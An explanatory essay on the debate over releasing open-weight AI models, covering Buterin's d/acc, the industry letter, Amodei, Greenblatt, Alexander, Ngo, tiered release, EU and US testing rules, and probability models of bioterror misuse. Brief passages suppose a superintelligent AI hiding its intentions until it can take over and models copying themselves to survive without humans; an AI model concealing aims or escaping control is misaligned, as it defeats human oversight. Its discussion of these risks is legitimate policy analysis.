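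Konwinski proposes a research commons, in which universities, companies and public funders would give independent scientists enough computing power to work on the most advanced AI. He compares it to the early internet, where engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee chose open standards that anyone could build on. With a commons, more scientists could look for dangers and correct one another's mistakes, even if some models were kept from general download. Konwinski does not discuss where he would draw that line. A commons with such limits would weaken the companies' control over research without giving every malicious person a copy of the restricted models, but ordinary citizens would not get copies either.

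### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum, thinks that spreading powerful technology is dangerous unless defence improves too. This idea underlies d/acc ("decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration"), the strategy that the LessWrong post on offence-dominant weapons rejects. Big Think traces d/acc to a 2023 essay in which Buterin answered the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Buterin revised the idea in *d/acc* (2025) after a year of criticism.

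He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, provided those technologies do not give more power to a central authority. He thinks democracy and easy defence depend on each other. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects people to fight until the strongest rules.

Buterin therefore criticises supporters of decentralised AI who neglect defence. They may prevent a dictatorship by the group they fear, but a catastrophe could still happen at any time, and a ruler could still take power by promising protection from one. He agrees with opponents of release on this, but disagrees with them about central control, because "the center is often itself the source of risk". For example, he says that government-funded research may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic (this is unproven), and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus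 was airborne. With AI, he worries most about armed forces, which governments usually exempt from safety laws.

Buterin illustrates what he wants with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Buildings filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that detect the virus. About 60 per cent of them wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out within two months. This is a threshold protection, but nobody has to organise it, because people reach the threshold by looking after their own health. Resistance to a tyrant is harder, since the first people to resist take the greatest risk.

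Critics concerned with AI safety objected that such defences might take half a century to build, while superintelligence might be only six years away. Buterin calls this the most compelling argument against his original essay. He suggests two ways to gain time. One is to make the users of AI legally liable, and perhaps the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over in a catastrophic attack, which would give those owners a reason to secure it.

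If liability is not enough, he would prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. A chip in industrial AI hardware would let the hardware run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would unlock every machine, so no government could make an exception for its army.

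Any one of the three bodies could then stop industrial AI everywhere. That is a surprising amount of central power for Buterin to accept, although the bodies could only stop the machines, not direct them. The pause would not affect home computers, so someone who had downloaded a small open-weight model could keep using it. Buterin expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He regards both measures as temporary.

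### The industry letter and the interests behind the dispute

In July 2026, while officials in Washington considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, technology companies published a letter defending open weights. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's page for the letter, which lists OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

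The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper and more widely available, increase competition, and free customers from depending on a single supplier. They admit that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban, because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need something comparable. Closed models can also fail or be broken into, and the signatories believe that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, parts whose failure alone brings down the whole system.

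They object to a market with too few suppliers, and their case for distributed power is mostly about customers. They do not mention tyranny. A company that runs its own copy of the model is safe if its supplier fails, but this does not show that citizens with their own copies could restrain a government.

They also compare open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can read source code and correct a faulty line, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that researchers only partly understand. Amodei agrees with the signatories about access and competition, but he doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

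Most people in this dispute have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on, and many smaller signatories build products on models they did not have to train. Simon Willison reports in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that Microsoft organised the letter. Two days before it appeared, more than 200 start-ups warned the government that restrictions could create a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Zuckerberg asks in his essay for looser American rules on training data, and both of Konwinski's companies signed the letter.

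The critics have interests too. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that the companies missing from the first list of signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the most to gain from a crackdown, though OpenAI and Google then signed. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban. He added that barring American businesses from using open models would shield AI companies from competition without stopping bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. The security expert Bruce Schneier suspects that Anthropic also raises its valuation by hinting at the abilities of a model it withholds. These motives are a good reason to check the factual claims on both sides,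 but they don't make the claims false.

### Whether people must be able to threaten their rulers

The commenter who objected to the central authority proposed in *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* defends distributed power much more bluntly. The commenter thinks cheap offence-dominant weapons would be good, because ordinary people keep their political rights only while they can threaten the powerful.

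The commenter argues that being economically useful is not enough to protect people from tyranny, since a slave can mine diamonds. Lords always profited from peasants and still exploited them. Firearms changed this because "a peasant could learn to shoot a knight dead", and the commenter believes this is basically why democracy exists. If only governments had AI weapons, the world could fill up with countries like North Korea, where people have no way to deter rulers who use nuclear weapons to deter foreign enemies. A small group with cheap weapons could hurt a state but never defeat it, and the commenter considers this desirable.

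The historical claim is doubtful. European armies used handheld guns widely in the sixteenth century, but absolute monarchy was at its strongest in the seventeenth, and most European men could not vote until the nineteenth century or later. Athens had a democracy without any guns. Kings could also buy more muskets than peasants could. Perhaps firearms helped instead because armies of musketeers needed so many men that rulers had to offer their subjects something in return for fighting. People's power would then have come from being able to refuse to serve. AI that replaced soldiers would take that power away, even if a model helped people make weapons.

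The commenter may be right about muskets, but the lesson may not apply to weapons of mass destruction. A peasant could aim a musket at the knight, but an engineered virus would kill other peasants too, probably before it reached a ruler in a bunker. A threat also works only if the person making it will hold back when the ruler gives in, and according to the post, probably not everyone in a large group would. Someone who attacked anyway might kill a few people with a musket, but millions with a pathogen.

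### How the replies answer the asymmetry argument

Some of these replies deny that one person can cause mass harm alone. Zuckerberg and Howard rely on this claim when they propose controlling materials and laboratory equipment. If an attacker needs a supplier, the attack fails when the supplier refuses, whatever the attacker has learned from the model. This reply works for any attack with a physical step that other people control.

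Protection may also need fewer people than opponents suppose. One team that finds a flaw in a program and publishes a fix can protect everyone who installs the fix, which is partly why the letter's signatories want many people to have capable models. However, this is protection against misuse, and only the commenter on firearms suggests that a few individuals could restrain a tyrant.

Howard, Buterin and the letter's signatories all argue that central control can also fail because of a single actor. An employee could steal the weights, or a few people inside a government could use its AI to stage a coup. If they are right, the premises of the asymmetry argument can still be true, but withholding weights is not obviously safer, because it also exposes everyone to one person's decision.

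Finally, the danger may exist whether or not a particular developer publishes its model. If so, the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models, tools and knowledge already make possible. Schneier makes a similar argument about Mythos, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public. AISI found GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, comparable at finding software flaws, and the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so its availability does not show that publishing equally capable weights would add nothing. A developer also can't use this argument if its model would be the most capable one that anybody can download. And if a release does add little to what attackers can do, it probably adds little to what citizens can do against a tyrant, apart from giving them a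 copy that nobody can withdraw.

The replies are also not all consistent with each other. If an individual can't cause mass harm without help from others, he can't restrain a ruler by threatening it alone. Likewise, if physical controls would stop a terrorist with a downloaded model, they should also stop a rebel.

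## Positions in between: release under conditions

Some writers accept that one malicious user could cause the worst harms, yet oppose a general ban on open weights. Most would attach conditions to release, such as safety tests, a delay or a vetted group of first users. One would leave open weights alone until a small disaster justifies restricting them. These writers disagree largely because they fear different things.

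### Testing every capable model

In *Our position on open-weights models*, published on Anthropic's website in July 2026, Dario Amodei denied wanting a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Publishing weights has little to do with this, because the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret for its army and security services. He would deny China advanced chips and act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the output of a rival's better one. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, and he thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American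 ones.

Misuse is a secondary concern for Amodei, though he accepts that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of it than closed ones. He proposes mandatory testing before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (an alignment failure is a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). The tests would apply to all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would exempt weaker ones, such as those from universities and start-ups. He wants to use the results to determine whether openness adds to the danger and whether developers can reduce it.

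He does not explain what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. A developer could still sell a closed model with dangerous abilities behind classifiers and account checks, but an open-weight model would have to be safe without them. If failing meant the developer could not publish the weights, the test would be much stricter for open-weight models and might rule out all the most capable ones, possibly soon. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

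Amodei also admits that testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might, because biological weapons made with AI would threaten China too. But in his post he discusses only tyranny by foreign governments, and does not address Howard's worry that safety rules leave a few companies with full access to models that the public cannot have.

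### Greenblatt's estimate of the death toll

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates the harm in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He wrote it after Anthropic announced that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. He guesses that if open-weight models did give amateurs significant help with bioweapons, releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody released such models and closed models had good safeguards.

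Most of these deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks the models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" per year. With exactly 0.1 per cent, the expected toll is

30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000 deaths a year.

This is less than a third of his figure. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33 per cent, or the average pandemic would have to kill about 100 million people. Greenblatt doesn't show this step, but he points out that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. If nine in ten of these pandemics killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 700 million, the average would be 97 million, and a 0.1 per cent chance would give almost exactly his estimate. The rare case would account for over 70 per cent of the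 expected deaths.

An expected toll of 100,000 is therefore compatible with no deaths in nearly every year. Even if the added chance of such a pandemic were 0.33 per cent a year, there would be a 97 per cent chance of ten years without one, so its absence over a decade would be very weak evidence that Greenblatt was wrong. His estimate depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are and how much models help them. Laboratory trials have tried to measure the second of these. He adds that one widely reported attack could inspire others, as mass shootings do in the United States.

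Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which puts the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To make up for this, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent more than offering the same model as a closed service. He doubts that it would. If these were the only costs and benefits, he would consider release harmful.

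Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits probably outweigh the harms, because open weights could reduce a larger danger, mainly that people lose control of AI rather than that a tyrant uses it. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, averaged over all outcomes. Researchers outside the AI companies need a model's weights to study its internal workings and retrain it freely. Capable open models also show the public what AI can do, and Greenblatt mentions in passing that greater awareness would make it harder to stage a coup with AI.

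On Greenblatt's numbers, even a very small benefit could outweigh the harm from open release. Five years of release would cause about 500,000 expected deaths, and the later toll is 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Release would therefore save lives overall if it reduced the later toll by more than one part in 3,200. But nobody can measure an effect this small, or even be confident that it is a reduction. Greenblatt notes that open weights also help outside researchers make AI more powerful, which he thinks is probably bad. If that effect were slightly stronger than the help to safety research, release would increase both dangers.

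One commenter on the post also found little sign that safety researchers used DeepSeek's largest open-weight models rather than small ones. Someone replied by pointing to research with medium-sized models and predicted that people would increasingly use larger ones. If small models are enough for most safety research, developers could publish those and withhold the large ones. Greenblatt similarly accepts that the benefits of open weights would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models.

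He does not campaign for release, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He would also consider it aggressive for a company to publish such a model unilaterally. But he advises people who worry mainly about losing control of AI not to campaign against release either, because they would be opposing a popular cause that probably helps them.

His view would change for more capable models. He thinks open weights would probably be harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. The danger from bioweapons would also rise sharply once models could significantly accelerate research into new ones. He wrote in 2025, and the best open-weight models have become much more capable since, so his argument may not apply to them for much longer.

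Greenblatt's reasoning doesn't depend on many people acting together, because one research team with a copy of the weights could discover something about controlling AI that helps everyone. Such a discovery would protect people against AI itself, but it would not stop a ruler whose AI did exactly what it was told.

### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander agrees that criminals and terrorists will misuse open weights, and he doubts that open weights can stay legal in the long run. But he does not want to spend effort pushing for a ban now. He thinks people refuse to make even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster, then accept drastic measures after the first one. So he would press for early action only where waiting for a first, small disaster would mean acting too late.

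He thinks it would be too late to act against a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to take over. Hacking is different because the damage would build up gradually. If criminals using open-weight models caused billions of dollars in damage, governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

Bioterrorism worries Alexander more, but most attackers have been incompetent. The median death toll in Wikipedia's list of non-state bioterrorist attacks is zero. Three classic agents, anthrax, ricin and botulinum toxin, do not spread from person to person as a pandemic virus does. Alexander expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. A campaign of anthrax letters might then kill two people instead of one, and governments would panic and ban everything.

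Alexander thinks the strongest objection is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. The first attack could then be the catastrophe. If attempts occur at random about once every five years and the interval lasts one year, there is an 82 per cent chance that it passes without an attempt. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If it made them ten times as frequent, the chance would fall to 14 per cent. He also thinks that hacking alone would attract enough attention.

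That last reply assumes that a wave of hacking would persuade governments to restrict models because of biological risks. They might instead pay for better software security and leave the models alone. Governments would also have to act before any developer, in any country, published a model that could help with the large attack. Closed models would probably reach that level about half a year before open ones, so testers could raise the alarm without waiting for any deaths. But governments would then be acting on a warning instead of a disaster, which Alexander doubts they will do.

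He is more sympathetic to the case for distributed power than Amodei or Greenblatt. He writes that only an open-weight model can really belong to its user, and that this could decide whether people enter the age of advanced AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". A yeoman was a small farmer who worked his own land and could benefit from owning it without organising his neighbours. The owner of a private model likewise escapes a company's rules without anyone else's help. Ownership makes the user independent of a supplier, but a government could still seize the model, just as it could seize a yeoman's land.

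Relying on a panic to produce rules also carries a risk of tyranny. Buterin warned that a ruler could take power by promising protection from catastrophe, and a government ready to "ban everything" after an attack might restrict much more than open weights. Careful rules written in advance could be less oppressive than rules written right after an attack.

### A head start for defenders

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, would like open models to stay a year or two behind the best closed ones, so that the world has time to evaluate and prepare for new dangers. When he proposed this, he believed the gap was already about that long. It has since shrunk to about half a year. If open models seemed likely to catch up, he would require a disclosure period, an idea he credits to Sam Marks. The developer would first let people use the model, perhaps through its own servers,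 so that they could build it into their defences, and would publish the weights later.

Ngo bases this on a custom in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and publishes the details only after the maker has had time to fix it. He wants the waiting period to have a fixed length, because officials and interest groups could otherwise extend it indefinitely. However, a fixed period might end before the defenders were ready.

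How much a delay helps depends on the kind of attack. For attacks on software, defenders could use the new model to find flaws and distribute fixes before attackers had their own copies. Operators of power grids and water systems would benefit less, because they often cannot install updates quickly. Against a pathogen, a few months would be enough to test the model and perhaps tighten screening of DNA orders, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine. Ngo himself expects attack to outpace defence in the long run, because human bodies stay about equally vulnerable whatever happens to infrastructure. If tests showed that a model could help someone cause a pandemic, a fixed delay would only postpone the danger, so the government would need the power to stop the release.

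Z.ai tried something similar with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited the risk of misuse and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then opened access more widely through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.ai chose these steps and judged the results itself, and other developers do not have to follow the same process.

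A disclosure period helps defenders less if the open model is well behind the frontier, since they have already had a closed model of similar ability for months. It helps most if an open-weight model takes the lead, but that is also when a delay most harms people who want protection from the owners of the best models. Until the weights were released, only the developer, its approved partners and perhaps a government would control a model of that quality. If some useful ability doubled every six months, a six-month lag would leave the owners of the best model twice as capable as everyone else, and a two-year lag sixteen times as capable. Someone who planned to seize power with AI could do so during the delay.

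Ngo's proposed delay would leave people without the latest models, but it would preserve one advantage of open weights, since no government could withdraw the older models people already had. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether a model six months or two years out of date is any use against someone with the latest one.

### Releasing models in tiers

Tiered release would apply different conditions to different models. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A model is in the green zone if its risks would remain acceptable even after somebody removed its safeguards. Its developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or restricts access to it, for instance to vetted researchers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If new evidence moves a model to the red zone after release, society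 has to rely on other defences.

The framework is stricter about open weights than about closed models with the same abilities. Under it, developers should judge a model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced actor could make from it. The framework also accounts for how much harm a society can absorb, so compulsory DNA screening or better software security could make it safe to publish a model that was previously too dangerous. Greenblatt similarly thinks that much better DNA screening could remove most of the biological risk from models that help amateurs, though not from models that help invent new weapons.

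Developers can also make a model less dangerous. Greenblatt guesses that filtering virology out of the training data, or making a model forget it, might reduce the risk by a factor of two or three. Tse and colleagues consider filtering more durable, because fine-tuning cannot restore knowledge the model never had. They report that researchers have undone some of the best forgetting methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. A user can still give a filtered model the missing information, however. Some researchers are trying to train dangerous abilities into a separate part of the model that the developer can leave out of the published version, but they have shown this only at small scale.

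The framework is less cautious in how it scales testing to a model's distance from the closed frontier, with only light checks for models well below it. As closed models improve, this threshold rises, so an open-weight model might get only light checks even though it can do what the most worrying closed model could do a year earlier. The framework's red lines partly correct for this because they do not depend on other companies' progress. Under the framework, developers should also review the total effect of successive releases, since many small increases in risk can add up.

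Özcan and colleagues describe what the restricted tiers could look like. Some researchers would download the weights after passing a credentials check, as they already do to get medical data from the UK Biobank. Others would work in a "sandbox", where they could experiment with the model but not copy the weights. Downloaded weights can leak. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

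Vetting also gives power to whoever does it. A government that controlled the vetting could give copies to its supporters and refuse them to journalists or opposition groups. Restricted tiers therefore keep many of the research benefits but give little protection against tyranny. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some models may become too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

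Tiers also need standards that developers share. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the same three writers, describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it in 2025. The company fine-tuned a version for malicious tasks, concluded that this version was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and then released the original. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. When each developer sets its own thresholds, the least cautious one decides what the public can download, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

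### Testing rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union comes closest to what Amodei proposes. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", including open-weight ones, and presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about that many. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Anyone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its abilities or systemic risk also takes on duties, but a terrorist would be very unlikely to comply.

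The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these requirements. According to Özcan and colleagues, it acknowledges that open weights are hard to monitor after release and focuses on safeguards and documentation beforehand. Developers carry out the evaluation themselves and do not need official approval to publish.

The United States relies on voluntary testing and has concentrated on closed models. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on the most advanced models. It directed three agencies, including the National Security Agency, to create secret tests of cyber abilities and decide which models were capable enough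 to count as "covered", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Companies may give the government access for up to 30 days before release (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The order expressly creates no compulsory licence, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes.

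In August, officials told AI companies that the testing framework would not cover open-weight models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* called this exclusion a setback for Amodei. The exemption has a rationale, since the closed models are the most capable and will probably show new dangers first. But early testing matters more for open-weight models, because a company can still restrict a closed one after release.

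Nine days after that meeting, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House planned to include open models once they reached the frontier. There is no public record that the White House adopted the plan. If "frontier" means the best model of the moment, the rule would rarely apply to open-weight models, which usually trail it by several months. If it means a fixed threshold of ability, the rule would eventually cover them. Outsiders cannot check which definition the government uses, because the framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

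CAISI can test open-weight models after release without anyone's permission, as it did with GLM-5.2. But Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that by November the centre had a new name, CAISSI, no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, and had stopped publishing its research. The same month, officials were considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Disclosure might reduce demand for the models, but it would not require testing or keep the models from anyone who wanted to do harm.

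Several American companies, including the open-weight publishers Meta and Nvidia, have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones the White House announced set no condition for publishing weights, and none of the Chinese companies that make the strongest open-weight models attended.

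## How the chance of at least one misuse grows with the number of holders

Most of the proposed conditions on release would reduce either the number of people who hold a dangerous model or each holder's chance of causing mass harm with it. Elementary probability shows how much each reduction achieves and how heavily the asymmetry argument depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

### The formula for independent holders

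Suppose that n people hold a model, that each of them causes mass harm with probability p, and that they act independently, so that one holder's behaviour has no bearing on another's. Each holder then causes no harm with probability 1 − p. The chance that all n cause no harm is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance P that at least one of them does cause it is what remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

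If each holder has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack is about 10 per cent with 100,000 holders, 63 per cent with a million and almost 100 per cent with ten million. A million holders would produce one attack on average, but sometimes two or more of them would attack, and 37 per cent of the time nobody would.

While np is well below 1, P is close to np, so doubling the number of holders roughly doubles the risk. As np grows further, P levels off towards 100 per cent. The value of a restriction therefore depends on the initial number of holders. Going from 100,000 holders to 50,000 cuts the risk from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent, but going from ten million to five million leaves it above 99 per cent. To bring the risk down to 1 per cent, a developer would have to limit the model to about 10,000 people, which a vetting scheme could do but a licence on a public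 download could not.

The levelling off also matters less if the disaster can happen more than once, as a pandemic that kills 30 million people could, unlike the end of civilisation. The expected number of attacks is np, which keeps rising in proportion to n and reaches ten with ten million holders. Halving that number of holders would prevent five attacks on average, even though at least one would remain almost certain.

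### When holders' chances rise and fall together

It is doubtful that the holders' chances of misusing the model are independent, because they all have the same weights. Whether those weights make an attack possible depends largely on the model and the attack, and much less on which holder tries it.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the attack is feasible. If it is, p is one in 100,000, and if it isn't, p is zero. The average p is still one in a million, but the overall chance of misuse with a million holders is now about 10 per cent instead of 63 per cent. This is because a million holders would almost certainly include a successful attacker if the attack is feasible, so the overall chance is about the same as the chance of feasibility.

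| Holders | Independent holders | Attack feasible with probability 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | almost 100% | 10% |

In the second version, growth from one million holders to ten million makes almost no difference. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the attack works, which a developer can investigate before release. That favours testing, but a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that kills millions is still very high.

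Holders can also influence one another. Greenblatt, for example, worries that one widely reported attack would inspire others. Such imitation raises the number of attacks but not the chance of the first one.

### Counting capable misusers

A more useful estimate counts only capable misusers in n and sets p to each one's chance of success. Download figures are the wrong value for n because nearly everyone who downloads a model has a p of zero.

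Whether amateurs or experts contribute more to the risk depends on how many steps an attack requires. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modelled a biological attack as a chain of independent steps, in a population where weak actors far outnumber powerful ones. When the attack requires many steps, a powerful actor is still the most likely perpetrator, but weak actors quickly become more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls.

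Suppose a thousand amateurs and one expert team each attempt an attack once. Each amateur has a 50 per cent chance of completing each step, and the team has a 99 per cent chance. If the attack has 20 steps, the expected number of successes is about 0.001 for all the amateurs combined and 0.8 for the team. If it has five steps, the甲 amateurs' total rises to about 31 and the team's to only 0.95. A model that completes some of the steps for its user therefore raises each amateur's chance of success and makes the number of amateurs matter more. How many steps a model can remove depends on why attempts fail.

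### How many people want to kill indiscriminately

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival, calls people who would destroy humanity if they could "omnicidal agents". In *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), Torres compares two imaginary worlds. Almost every citizen of world A has access to weapons that could destroy the world, while world B has only one such weapon, which a quarter of the population can access. Torres argues that the people matter at least as much as the technology. By the formula, if the two populations are the same size, world A is safer despite having more holders whenever p is more than four times as high in world B.

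Torres's work classifies such people but does not count them. According to *Who shapes global risk?*, an overview of this literature, two 2018 papers by Torres catalogue the kinds of individuals and groups that might destroy the world, on purpose or by accident. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, gave historical examples of each kind. One real example shows that p is not zero for everybody, but we cannot calculate a rate from a list of examples.

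Any rate has to come from guesses about narrower groups. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, who works at the research organisation GovAI, considered individuals and very small groups who would engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti estimated that about 150,000 people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million with a first degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others could afford the equipment. Righetti then guessed that 0.3 per million people in the first group, 0.03 per million in the second and 0.01 per million in the third would spend at least a month trying in a given year.

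Multiplying these figures gives fewer than three people a year worldwide, most of them without a scientific degree. Righetti draws on past terrorist plots and a survey of experts and forecasters to estimate that about a third of those who put in a month would continue for three months, and 8 per cent for a year.

Bostrom's figure of one person in a million, or about 8,000 people, is roughly three thousand times Righetti's. This is partly because Bostrom meant everyone who would destroy civilisation given the means, whether or not they ever begin, while Righetti counts only those who start work on a virus in a particular year. The gap also shows how little anyone knows about the number of people who would try, and Righetti gives the evidence on this a low rating.

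*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of past attacks mostly to technological limits. On this view, many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Another explanation is that very few people want a catastrophe. Past data cannot easily separate the two, because a person who wants to start a pandemic but knows it is impossible may do nothing that anyone would notice. If technology has been the obstacle, better open-weight models could sharply increase the number of attempts, but if motives are rare, most of the people who gain the ability will never use it.

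Righetti takes a middle course and assumes that capable AI would double the share of people without doctorates who try. In this scenario, AI also raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points, and helps them plan an attack. The number of people able to engineer a virus would rise elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise less, about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, because most of the newly capable people come from groups that are less likely to try. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower median estimates, 0.1 and 0.6 per cent.

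Righetti's estimate for the scenario with AI is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.15 to 13 per cent a year. The estimates cover AI systems in general, without further safeguards, so they do not isolate the effect of publishing weights.

### Risk over time and Sotos's model

Risk accumulates over years in the same way as it does over holders. If the yearly risk stays constant at r, the chance of at least one disaster in t years is 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ. A yearly risk of 0.15 per cent becomes 1.5 per cent over a decade, and 1.0 per cent becomes 9.6 per cent. At the upper end of Righetti's interval, 13 per cent a year, the chance over a decade is about 75 per cent.

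Under these assumptions, ten holders for one year are as dangerous as one holder for ten years. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built a model on this idea. John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, wanted to know whether widely available biotechnology could explain why nobody has detected other civilisations in the galaxy. The model has two parameters. E is the number of individuals, groups or states that have the means to end civilisation, and P is the yearly chance that any one of them does so. (This P corresponds to p in the formula above.) They act independently, and the first attack ends everything, so the chance that civilisation survives for y years is

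(1 − P)^(E × y).

Setting this equal to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

To estimate E roughly, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. About 1.56 million names appeared on those articles, about 180,000 of them on five or more. Sotos then supposed that a few innovations gave 10,000 people the means to end civilisation, and that each had a one in ten million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of collapse would reach 1 per cent after about ten years, and the median survival time would be about 700 years. If all 180,000 regular authors had the means, the median would be about 39 years. If E grows by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

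E is much smaller than the number of people who know how a weapon works, because Sotos counts only those who can both make and deliver it. Sotos puts E for nuclear weapons at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although their designs are comparatively well known. By the same standard, someone who has downloaded an AI model that can explain a pathogen does not count towards E without the laboratory and skill to produce it. Effective defences also lower E in Sotos's model. They are the main way the risk from a published AI model could fall over time, since nobody can take back the copies.

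The results depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that the first attack ends civilisation. Sotos generalised an earlier model by Cooper, in which each of ten billion people had a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a pathogen, but each attack killed about half the population. In Cooper's model, humanity lasted 8,000 years on average before fewer than 4,000 people were left. With the same population and yearly chance, Sotos's formula gives civilisation a median lifespan of about six hours.

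The other assumption is the value of P, which Sotos chose for illustration. P covers accidents and folly as well as malice, and no data support one in ten million over one in ten billion. If P were one in ten billion, the median survival time with 10,000 people would be 700,000 years.

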